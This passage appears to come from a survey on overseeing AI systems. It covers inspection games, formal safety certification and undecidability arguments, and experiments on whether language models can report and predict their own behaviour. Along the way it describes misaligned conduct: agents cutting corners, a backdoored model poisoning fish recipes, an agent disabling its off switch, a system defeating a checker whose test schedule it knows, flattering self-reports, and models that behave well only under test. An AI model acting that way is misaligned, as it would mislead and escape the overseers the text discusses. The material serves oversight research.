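If the overseer always checked the agent's work, the agent would be honest and checking would waste her time. If she never checked, the agent would always cut corners. In the only Nash equilibrium, she checks 10 percent of the time and the agent cuts corners 5 percent of the time. Agents with a reflective oracle would play this equilibrium. Even though each would know the other's probabilities, the agent would still get away with bad work 4.5 percent of the time.

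The overseer does better if she can commit to a policy first. If she announces that she will check a random 11 percent of the work, and the agent believes her, its expected payoff from cutting corners is 0.89 × 1 − 0.11 × 9 = −0.1. The agent therefore works honestly, and her average loss falls from 1 to 0.11. She can do this without an oracle if she has a rough idea of what the agent stands to gain and can keep it from finding out which pieces of work she will check.

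## Certifying that an AI system is safe

Random checks catch bad work only after an agent has done it. If one failure would do too much harm, an overseer may want a certificate before anyone uses the system. A certificate is a justified statement that the system will behave acceptably. The checker that issues it may be a person, a program or the AI system itself.

In 2024, David Dalrymple and others described a family of such proposals, which they called guaranteed safe AI. Each has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which other people can audit, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The aim is a quantitative guarantee, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm.

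Suppose an AI system controls the gates of a dam, and the water must never rise above a red line. According to the world model, the level rises by at most 10 centimetres an hour, the gates take three hours to open fully, and the level stops rising once they are open. A designer can then prove that the dam is safe with any controller that starts opening the gates when the water is 40 centimetres below the line and keeps them open until the level has fallen. The water can rise only 30 centimetres before the gates are fully open. The proof relies on one general property of the controller, so the designer doesn't need to predict anything else it does.

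The guarantee is only as reliable as the world model. If there is a 1 percent chance that the model underestimates how fast the water can rise, the real risk of a flood may be close to 1 percent, even if the proven bound is below one in a million.

### Does the world model have to contain the overseer?

If an operator can override the dam's controller, the world model has to include the override, but it doesn't have to predict the operator. The designer can try to prove that the water stays below the safe limit whatever she does. The proof fails if she can hold the gates shut during a storm. The designer can then limit the override or assume, for example, that she releases the gates within an hour of an alarm. That assumption is a prediction, but it covers only one of her responses.

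This approach works less well when a system acts mainly through people. If an AI system advises a doctor, and the world model allows the doctor to react in any way, no advice is provably safe. The verifier needs a model of how doctors respond to advice, which brings back the problems of treating a person as a function. Like the forecast of a supplier's bankruptcy, a certificate may also affect whether its own claim is true. If the proof assumes that the operator looks at the gauge every hour, she may stop looking once she hears that the system has a certificate.

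The world model also has to represent the AI system's outputs, but it can often leave out the computation that produces them. The proof about the dam covers every controller that follows the rule for opening the gates. If a simple device enforces that rule, the controller can be any program. This approach fails if the AI system can affect the world in ways the model leaves out, for example by persuading an engineer to rewire the gates or exploiting a fault in the device. A model that covered every such route would have to contain the AI system's own program and hardware, as well as anyone trying to predict it. It would then face the same limits as Emmy, the embedded agent who can't hold a complete model of herself.

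The specification raises a separate problem. Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that no specification can fully capture a concept like harm. Let H(O) be our uncertainty about which outcomes are harmful, and let I(O; S) be the amount by which knowing the specification S reduces it. Young claims that I(O; S) < H(O) whenever harm is ambiguous or depends on context, which means only that some uncertainty remains after we know the specification. The theorem Young cites from information theory shows that I(O; S) can't be greater than H(O). To conclude that it must be smaller, Young relies on the philosophical premise that harm lies outside any set of rules. This premise is plausible, but the mathematics adds little to it. The dam's designer avoids the problem by specifying a water level instead of harm, so the certificate covers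 only the water level.

### Every program or one program

Several authors argue from Rice's theorem that nobody can certify advanced AI systems as safe. The theorem concerns checkers that must work for every program, so an argument based on it may not apply to a single system that a designer has chosen.

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) use a contrary program to prove that no program can decide whether an arbitrary AI model always satisfies a judge, a function that accepts or rejects each output given its input. They stress that the result concerns arbitrary models, and they recommend that developers start with parts that provably have the desired property and combine them only in ways that preserve it. Infinitely many systems can be built this way, without a universal verifier.

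Melo and colleagues' main example is halting. An ordinary neural network always halts, because each layer does a fixed amount of arithmetic, so a checker could in principle apply the judge to its output for every input of a given length. A language model that works in a loop, as agents do, may never stop. They therefore add a counter or other built-in mechanism that forces it into a final state after a set number of steps. They suggest limiting the number of cases to about 2⁸⁰, with about 32 final states for human specialists to examine one by one. But a computer checking a billion cases per second would still need about 38 million years to check 2⁸⁰ cases.

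Knowing that a program halts on every input is not enough to decide whether it ever misbehaves. For example, a program could take a number n, run a second program for n steps, and misbehave if the second program has halted by then. The first program always halts, but it misbehaves on some input exactly when the second program eventually halts, so no checker can decide for every program of this form whether it ever misbehaves. The method of Melo and colleagues works because they also fix the length of the input. As they point out, halting helps make it possible to decide whether a system is aligned but doesn't make it aligned.

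*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) objects that safety remains undecidable in general even if AI systems are limited to finite machines. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary statement of first-order logic is true in every finite structure. So although a checker can examine one finite computer exhaustively, it can't decide in general whether a safety property holds on all finite computers. Gumbau Mezquita argues that an advanced system needs the general guarantee because it may turn itself into something new.

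This doesn't follow if the system stays on the same computer. Its code is part of the computer's memory, so an exhaustive check of that computer covers every later version of the system, though the check would take far too long in practice. The objection is stronger for a system that can acquire new hardware.

### Soundness, completeness and speed

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that a verifier can't have all three of the following properties:

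- It is sound, so it never certifies an unsafe system.
- It is complete, so it certifies every safe system.
- It is tractable, so its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the system's size.

Agarwal argues partly from computational complexity. Checking even simple properties of ordinary feed-forward networks is NP-complete, and for architectures that can run any program it is undecidable. Agarwal notes that the undecidability result doesn't apply to deployed language models with fixed context windows and limited numerical precision. For them the obstacle is time, but the NP-completeness proof concerns the worst case over all networks, which a developer who designs a network to be easy to check may never encounter.

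The other argument, a statistical one, is that a fast verifier can try only finitely many inputs, and a safe system and an unsafe one might agree on all of them. Agarwal illustrates this with a classifier that takes a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number is above a threshold θ. The classifier is safe if θ is at most 0.05. If no test input is in the interval from 0.04 to 0.06, the tests can't distinguish a safe classifier with θ = 0.04 from an unsafe one with θ = 0.06.

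But the checker knows where the limit is and can test the classifier at exactly 0.05. If the output is 1, θ must be below 0.05, and the only safe classifier that fails this test has θ exactly 0.05. A checker with access to the code can read θ directly. For a large AI system, a single test is unlikely to be so informative, so the argument does limit what a checker can learn through black-box access, but not what it can learn by analysing the system's code.

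Agarwal's own experiment used such a checker. The network had two inputs and 32 hidden units, and its output was supposed to be at least 0.5 whenever both inputs were between 0.5 and 1. The checker used interval bound propagation, which calculates the range of values each layer could produce from the previous layer's range. It certified 49 percent of that input region. The certified part contains infinitely many points, and the checker didn't have to test any of them.

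For larger parts, the calculated ranges became too wide and the checker's results were inconclusive. The method is sound but can greatly overestimate a range. If x lies between 0 and 1, for example, it may put x − x between −1 and 1, although x − x is always 0. Dividing the region into smaller pieces gives tighter ranges but takes more computation. The 49 percent figure therefore applies to one method used on one network, and other methods might certify more.

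### Systems that rewrite themselves

Gumbau Mezquita also applies Rice's theorem to self-modification, treated as a rule that turns each version of a program into the next. If the rule makes at least one safe program unsafe, and a program that never outputs anything is unsafe both before and after the change, then no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the rule preserves its safety status. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that even if we know the current version is safe, no algorithm can determine whether the next one will be. On this view, only a system whose behavior has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate.

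The conclusion fails for Gumbau Mezquita's example, in which a program is safe if it produces an output for every input, and Φ removes the program's response to every input except 0. If the current version is safe, the next one never is, so a checker that always predicts "unsafe" is always right. Only the safety of the current version is undecidable, which Rice's theorem already proves.

The conclusion does hold for some other rules. Suppose a program is safe if it produces an output for the input 0. Let Φ treat that output as the code of another program, and let the next version run that program and produce an output once that program halts. If the current version is safe, the next one is safe exactly when the other program halts, which no checker can decide in general.

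A designer can choose a rule that avoids this problem. For instance, the system might switch to a new version only when a fixed checker has accepted a proof that the new version is safe. It could then keep changing forever, with a certificate for every version. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricting Φ can avoid the theorem but says that doing so sacrifices some self-improvement. How much is lost depends on how many useful changes have proofs that the system can find.

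### Supervisors of supervisors

If no simple checker can certify an advanced AI system, a second advanced system might supervise it, but Gumbau Mezquita argues that this leads to an endless regress. A supervisor weaker than the system will miss some of what it does, and an equally powerful one needs a supervisor of its own, so the top supervisor is always uncertified. Gumbau Mezquita thinks that debate and iterated amplification face the same choice between a supervisor that is too weak and one that nobody can certify.

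The argument assumes that every powerful supervisor can rewrite itself in ways that might make it unreliable, but a designer can use a supervisor that never changes. It also assumes that a supervisor must be able to represent everything the system might do. A proof checker like Lean doesn't need to, and neither does the judge in doubly-efficient debate. The regress can therefore end with a small, fixed program that people can inspect. They still have to trust this program, the computer it runs on and the axioms it uses, so Gumbau Mezquita is right that nothing above the top level certifies it.

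Gumbau Mezquita proves that if a checker tests each new version of a system only on a finite set of inputs chosen in advance for that version, some sequence of versions passes every test even though every version is unsafe. For example, if the checker tests version 10 on inputs 0 to 10, that version might handle them all correctly and fail on 11. When the checker adds input 11 to test version 11, that version handles it but fails on 12.

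This construction depends on the system knowing the test schedule. If the overseer picks her tests at random and keeps them secret, a system that often fails on the inputs she draws from is unlikely to keep passing. A new version must also wait for its test results before it starts work, or it will act without a certificate while the tests are running.

### Certifying corrigibility

The word "arbitrary" fits best when an attacker has chosen the program. Nayebi considers agents whose five built-in values someone may have overwritten. No procedure can decide, for every such agent, whether it could ever violate corrigibility. The proof works like the one about the emailed file, using an agent that disables its off switch if some other program halts.

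Nayebi lists three ways to respond: restrict the agents to a class that a checker can handle, accept statistical guarantees, or rely on several layers of incentives, detection and response. Nayebi doubts that people would accept the restriction. But an overseer who fears tampering can compare the agent's code with the approved version and refuse to run it if they differ. This is easy because she only has to compare the code, not work out what it does. However, every legitimate update also has to wait for approval.

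A corollary extends the impossibility result to agents that can consult an oversight protocol such as debate. Nayebi places the set of agents that might misbehave at level Π(k+1) of the arithmetical hierarchy, where k measures how powerful the protocol is. This hierarchy classifies problems by the pattern of "there is" and "for every" needed to state them, and problems at a Π level begin with "for every".

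The set of agents that might misbehave is at level Σ(k+1), because an agent belongs to it if there is a time at which it might misbehave. The formula Nayebi derives begins "for every time t", but it describes the agents that never misbehave. When k is 0, the simplest case, we can confirm that an agent might misbehave by finding one run in which it does, but no finite search of its runs can confirm that it never will. The published level would imply the reverse. The error doesn't affect the main conclusion, since the problem is undecidable at either level.

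Nayebi then claims that certification becomes tractable if the checker considers only the first H steps. An agent counts as safe here if the probability of a violation within those steps is exactly zero. The checker simulates the agent many times, with random noise added to each result to protect privacy. It answers "safe" if the estimated probability of a violation is below one quarter.

This test can't distinguish a zero probability of unsafe behavior from a tiny positive one. Suppose an agent draws 100 random bits and disables its off switch only if they match a stored password. The chance of a match is 1/2¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁰. The agent is unsafe by Nayebi's definition, but the test will almost certainly classify it as safe.

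A better test is unlikely to make the claim true. An agent might disable the switch only when its random bits solve some logic puzzle. The probability of a violation would then be exactly zero if the puzzle had no solution, so a fast and reliable test would also solve NP-complete problems quickly. Nayebi's result depends on assuming a gap between safe and unsafe agents, for example that every agent is either perfectly safe or misbehaves at least half the time.

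Sampling works better if the overseer can tolerate a small risk. If 2,995 independent simulations show no violation, she can be 95 percent confident that the probability of a violation is below 1 in 1,000. For a limit of one in a million, she needs about three million simulations. This is feasible for many systems, but the simulations must include realistic users, so she again needs a model of how people behave.

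### Systems that check their own rules

Some developers train a language model to judge its own answers by a list of written principles, which they call a constitution. Young (2025), in *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification*, asks whether such a system can verify that it has interpreted its principles correctly. In Young's simplified version, each ambiguous term has two possible meanings, and constraints rule out some combinations. The system must determine whether any choice of meanings satisfies all the constraints.

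Young gives an example with three terms:

| Term | One meaning | The other meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Provide what users ask for | Serve users' best interests |
| Honest | Don't state falsehoods | Actively correct misconceptions |
| Privacy | Don't share data externally | Don't record conversations |

A system that gives users whatever they ask for needs a record of the conversation, so the first meaning of "helpful" rules out the second meaning of "privacy". A system that actively corrects misconceptions must serve users' best interests, because users may not have asked to be corrected. Five of the eight combinations satisfy both constraints.

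Young proves that the general problem is NP-complete by translating 3-SAT into it. 3-SAT is a standard logic problem: determine whether some assignment of "true" and "false" to a set of variables satisfies a list of conditions, each offering three alternatives. The translation turns each variable into a term with two meanings and each condition into a constraint. The self-reference in the name doesn't contribute to the difficulty, because the system only has to determine whether the constraints are consistent.

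Young infers from this result that a system that responds quickly under a complex constitution can't be fully verifying its interpretation. This is doubtful, because the proof concerns the hardest possible constitutions, and a developer's one constitution may not be among them. Someone could also check that constitution once, before training, and the system could reuse the result. Many constitutions are easy to check. Each constraint in Young's example links only two terms, and fast methods exist for all problems of that kind. Young suggests writing rules so that settling the meaning of one term settles the next, but such rules can't express every combination of alternatives a developer might want.

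Finding a consistent interpretation may not help much. The five interpretations in the example don't all give "helpful" the same meaning, and the constraints don't identify which one the developers intended. Young recommends that a system stop and ask a person when it finds such a difference over a safety-critical term. Even a system that knows the intended meaning may not act on it, so certifying its interpretation doesn't establish how it will behave.

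### What a designer can still certify

Several kinds of certificate avoid complete prediction, and each has a price:

| Method | What it can establish | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Proof-carrying design | A given program or action is safe if the axioms are true | The system can't use safe options for which it has no manageable proof |
| Restricted class of programs | Every program in the class has the property | Some useful programs fall outside the class |
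| Bounded horizon | No violation occurs in the first H steps | The system may misbehave at step H + 1, and an exact check may take too long |
| Statistical testing | Violations are probably rarer than some limit | Rare violations can escape, and real use may differ from the tests |
| Checking each action | The system carries out only actions that the judge accepts | Each action has to wait, and the system needs a reliable judge and a safe fallback |

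A proof-carrying design requires the system to prove that an option is safe before using it. This suits a system that runs a dam better than one that advises a doctor, because we have good equations for how water flows. In an emergency, the system may have to give up a safe action because it can't prove in time that the action is safe.

Checking each action requires the least knowledge of the agent. Melo and colleagues describe a filter that runs the judge on every output and replaces any rejected output with a fixed one that the judge accepts. The filter works for any model that halts, however complicated its code, because the judge checks outputs that already exist and doesn't have to predict them. It therefore works even on a contrary program. The guardrail in the "Scientist AI" proposal also checks actions one at a time, using estimated probabilities of harm.

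The judge still has to predict what an action will do to the world. It may also miss harm that builds up over several actions. For example, an agent could order the ingredients of a poison from different shops, and each order might look innocent. A judge that sees the whole history is more likely to notice this, but it needs more time and a better model of the world. A safe fallback can also be hard to find. It is usually safe for a travel assistant to do nothing when the judge rejects its plan, but doing nothing at a dam during a storm could cause a flood.

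Designers can also add limits that don't depend on software. Young proposes hardware that restricts a robot's speed, force and reach, and compares it to a circuit breaker, which trips at a certain current whatever the software does. An engineer can test such a limit without knowing the robot's goals. However, the limit also restricts useful movements, and it doesn't protect against a system that causes harm only through what it writes.

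## How well language models predict their own behaviour

An overseer who can't prove how an AI system will behave might ask the system instead. A language model can describe its own tendencies, predict its answers or report its mistakes, and several proposals rely on these reports being accurate. None of these proposals requires the model to predict itself completely, because each relies on a report about one piece of work, one answer or one general tendency.

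### What the proposals ask of a model

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early method for training models to report when they have broken instructions or taken shortcuts. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, the researchers had GPT-5 do a task and then report whether it had complied with OpenAI's safety policy in a quarter of its training episodes. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compare this to an anonymous tip line, because a model can collect a reward for turning itself in and still keep the reward from its bad behaviour (quoted in Willison, 2026).

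A confession describes finished work, so the model doesn't have to predict anything. Often it doesn't need special knowledge of itself either. For example, if the instructions set a limit of 200 words and the answer has 260, anyone can find the violation by counting. But the model would need such knowledge to admit that it had guessed a figure instead of calculating it. Someone also has to judge whether the confession is honest, so training could produce a human simulator that confesses only what the judge would believe.

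An auditor may instead want to know what a model has learned. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) gave each of seven versions of Qwen3-14B a hidden behaviour. One version added a poisonous ingredient to fish recipes but not to other recipes. To make a model report its behaviour, they compared its activations (the numbers a network computes as it processes text) on its training data with those on ordinary prompts. They then trained a small add-on that keeps the difference active while the model answers general questions, such as whether anything about its replies is unusual.

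This method detected all seven behaviours. An older method trains one add-on on a collection of models and applies it to new ones. Its success rate ranged from zero to 100 percent, and where it failed completely, it reported a wrong behaviour more than 95 percent of the time. The newer method needs the model's training data, and an auditor reading that data might notice the poisoned recipes anyway. The method is more useful when a model has learned something broader than its data suggest, and Kutsyk and Zieliński found that the reports could reveal this too.

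An agent that defers to others when it is likely to be wrong only needs to estimate its own reliability. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) let models either answer hard questions or pass them to a teammate whose record they had seen. Many models tended to keep the questions they could answer, but the correlation never exceeded 0.3 after Ackerman controlled for visible signs of difficulty. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet delegated well enough for its team to outscore either member alone, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two sets of questions.

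### Forecasting a single answer

In 2024, Felix Binder and others trained language models to predict their own answers to hypothetical questions. For example, a model had to predict whether it would choose the wealth-seeking option if someone asked about charging customers for software updates. They then trained a second model on the same facts about the first, but the first model still predicted itself better than the second did. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) takes this as a sign that the model has information about itself that its behaviour alone doesn't reveal.

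Researchers call this privileged access. An observer without it can still forecast well by inference from the question, the model's past answers or general knowledge of AI systems. Binder's comparison is meant to separate privileged access from inference by giving the second model the same record. But that model might have done worse only because it had seen too few examples.

Privileged access also doesn't have to involve self-awareness. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) note in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a model could predict its answer by simulating the processing that would produce it. But a model can't run itself on another prompt while it is replying. In an example from *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025), a user called Annie asks a model how it would reply to someone called Eliza. The model has to estimate that reply without producing it in a separate conversation.

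Other comparisons found no advantage. In one, researchers asked models whether sentences were grammatical and compared the answers with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) attributes most of the apparent self-knowledge in this experiment to similarity between models.

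Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, tested models without training them to predict themselves. In one task, a model had to name the kth word of its own reply (k from 1 to 10) without first writing out the reply or any reasoning. Scores ranged from 38 to 60 percent. Across the benchmark, models generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021).

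Naphade and colleagues asked whether a model can forecast where its reasoning will lead. They had models reason through each ethical dilemma ten times and recorded how often the models chose each option. Then, without allowing any reasoning, they asked the models to forecast what they would choose after reasoning and, separately, to answer the dilemma immediately. GPT-5.2's forecasts were much closer to its reasoned choices than its immediate answers were.

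The researchers call this definitive evidence that models can access their own long-term behaviour. A simpler explanation is that asking a model what it would decide after careful thought may just make it consider the dilemma more broadly. Their analysis of another model, Qwen3-32B, gives some support to this, because that model spread its attention over more of the text when forecasting.

### Noticing a change in one's own state

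Researchers can change a model's internal state without changing the text it reads, which rules out many ways the model might infer the change from that text. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic recorded a model's activations for a concept, such as poetry, and added them while the model was answering a prompt unrelated to that concept. In the prompt, he explained that researchers might inject a thought and asked the model whether it noticed one.

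At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named the injected concept in about 20 percent of trials, before writing anything that revealed it. It reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, 2 of 50 answers suggested awareness of the concept.

Models may be able to detect more than they report. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reproduced the main result in the open model Qwen-32B and found signs of detection in the probabilities of possible answers, even when the model denied detecting anything. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which a little extra training raised detection to as much as 95.5 percent, with no false alarms. The trained model also named 71.2 percent of concepts it had not seen in training.

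However, *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) concluded from replications in open models that a model may notice that something is wrong without knowing what. Singh and colleagues then tested whether models can distinguish a change to their activations from a strange prompt. They wrote prompts telling the models that they were obsessed with some concept, but injected nothing. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's pattern, still often reported an injected thought. Even when they could also answer that someone had manipulated the text, they couldn't reliably tell the two cases apart.

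A general alarm of this kind could still be useful to an overseer, who may care more about whether someone has tampered with a model than about how the model detects it. But it is weak evidence that models can inspect their own thoughts. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) tests a more specific ability. The researchers alter the activations at one position in a text and ask the model which position they changed. The text stays the same, so the model can't work out the answer from the words alone. The study also identifies internal components that affect which position the model reports.

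The wording of a question can be enough to predict the answer, even when the question is about a model's internal states. In an earlier experiment, models had to predict how strongly they would hold to a remembered fact when a document contradicted it, using categories calculated from their own activations. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers that saw only the names in the question, such as "France" and "Rome". On one version of the task, the classifiers were right 50 percent of the time for Llama 3-70B and 57 percent for Gemma 3-27B, compared with 46 and 48 percent for the models themselves.

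Training can also produce reports that are correct for the wrong reason. Someone who knows only that it is January may be right to say it is cold outside, but would say the same on an unusually warm day. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found that after ordinary fine-tuning, models' reports didn't depend on the internal signal they were supposed to describe. Altering the signal during training fixed this, because the correct report then changed with the signal. The experiment doesn't show whether models have privileged access before such training.

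Another check is to show the model's visible output to an independent observer, in case an injected concept has leaked into the wording. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) found no earlier study that did this for altered internal states. It includes such an observer, but its comparison changes, another control, were fully matched in impact for only one of eight models.

### Describing one's general behaviour

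Detecting an injected concept is very different from knowing how often one would lie under pressure. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested the second ability in 12 models, using nine sets of behavioural tests. One set measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user objected, with a separate rate for each academic subject. The researchers asked each model to predict its rates and compared the predictions with its actual rates. A correlation of 1 would mean the predictions rose and fell exactly in line with the measured rates, and 0 would mean no relationship.

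| Source of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The same question, but about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model, given its own record in other situations | 0.19 |
| Another model, given the same record | 0.28 |
| The model, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The same questions, but about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
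| Other models' predictions about themselves, given the exact questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

More information improved the predictions, but asking a model about itself did not. Each model's predictions fitted the behaviour of other models almost as well as its own. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models mostly describe AI assistants in general, probably because their training text contains so much about such assistants. The models behaved differently from one another in many of the tests, so their predictions could have reflected those differences.

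The models' predictions were also flattering, with rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. An overseer should therefore give little weight to a model's assurance that it would never do something, and may learn more by asking what a typical AI agent would do.

These results seem to conflict with those of Naphade and colleagues because the tasks are different. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that when a model processes a prompt, the information that determines its answer is already present and could help it predict that answer. A rate across hundreds of situations isn't present in that processing. To predict that rate, the model would need to have learned it as a fact about itself.

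Blandfort and Pawar tried to teach four models to predict their own behaviour by training them on records of it. The models learned to predict the recorded behaviour, but the training also changed how they behaved, so their answers partly described their behaviour before the training. An accurate self-description would have to be a fixed point, meaning that the model would still fit the description after learning it. Developers could measure the new behaviour and train again, as with the bankruptcy forecasts, but this process is not guaranteed to converge.

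### Answering differently from one's own forecast

Suppose a developer tells a model to forecast whether its next reply will be "yes" or "no", and then to reply with the opposite. If the model follows the instruction, its forecast is always wrong, however well it can otherwise predict itself. Hubinger and colleagues describe the reverse problem, in which a model treats its task as predicting its own output. Any output is then a correct prediction, so accuracy doesn't favour one output over another.

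Experiments can test whether a model can avoid an answer it would otherwise give. In Ackerman's Second Chance Game, a model sees a question it has answered before, but not its answer. The prompt states that the answer was wrong and asks for a different one. The model has to work out what it would have answered and choose something else. The task involves no contradiction, because the answer to avoid was given in an earlier conversation and the new answer doesn't change it.

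Models sometimes change their answers for no good reason, so Ackerman also measured how often they did so after a neutral message that the first answer had been lost. If a model changes 10 percent of its answers after the neutral message and 55 percent in the game, it has achieved half of the possible increase. The best models achieved about that much. Picking at random from four options would have changed 75 percent of the answers, more than any model changed.

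Three OpenAI models, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, nevertheless showed signs of identifying which answer to avoid. When they changed their answer, they tended to switch to their original second choice, and their choices didn't become more random. Only these three passed all of Ackerman's checks on both sets of multiple-choice questions. However, models were more likely to change answers they had low confidence in. We would expect the opposite from a model that could simulate itself, since a confident answer should be the easiest to predict and avoid.

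The task is harder if the answer to avoid comes from a copy that is trying to do the same thing. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked 16 models to name things such as a city or a colour. Depending on the instructions, the model could give any answer, had to match another player or had to differ from one. The table shows how often two players gave the same answer:

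| Players | Any answer | Try to match | Try to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |

If both copies are deterministic and receive the same prompt, they always give the same answer. Perfect self-knowledge wouldn't help, because whatever one copy did to avoid matching the other, the other would do too. They need some randomness or some difference between them to give different answers. Models did better when Ballestero and colleagues told them to list many possible answers and pick one at random. Models that reason before answering also did better than those that don't, but Gemma3-27B still matched its copy 93 percent of the time.

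### Longer outputs, unfamiliar situations and stronger models

Self-prediction seems to get worse over long interactions, though the evidence is indirect. When Blandfort and Pawar showed models the exact questions, the correlation between predicted and actual behaviour was 0.43 for how often the models answered correctly in each subject and 0.37 for giving in to objections. It was 0.11 and 0.22 for two measures of behaviour in longer tasks with tools. These tests differ in more than length, and for the longer tasks the models saw only the opening situation. There is no good evidence on how fast accuracy falls as the same kind of output gets longer, and the scores for predicting the kth word cover only the first ten words.

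The benefits of training seem to be narrow in unfamiliar situations. Models that Blandfort and Pawar trained to predict their rates of behaviour didn't get better at predicting their behaviour from the exact questions, and the gains didn't transfer broadly to other tests. The older method for revealing hidden behaviours worked on some models and failed completely on others.

More capable models show better self-knowledge on some measures, but not on all. Newer models did better in both of Ackerman's games, and the two most capable models in Lindsey's experiment were the best at noticing injected concepts, although the rest showed no clear trend. Blandfort and Pawar detected no improvement in self-reports when they compared six smaller models with Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The difference in correlation was 0.02, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.17,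 so they can't rule out a modest improvement.

These self-prediction tests also don't show whether the models recognised that they were being tested. A model that behaves well only during tests could predict its test results perfectly and still give an overseer the wrong idea of what it will do in real use.
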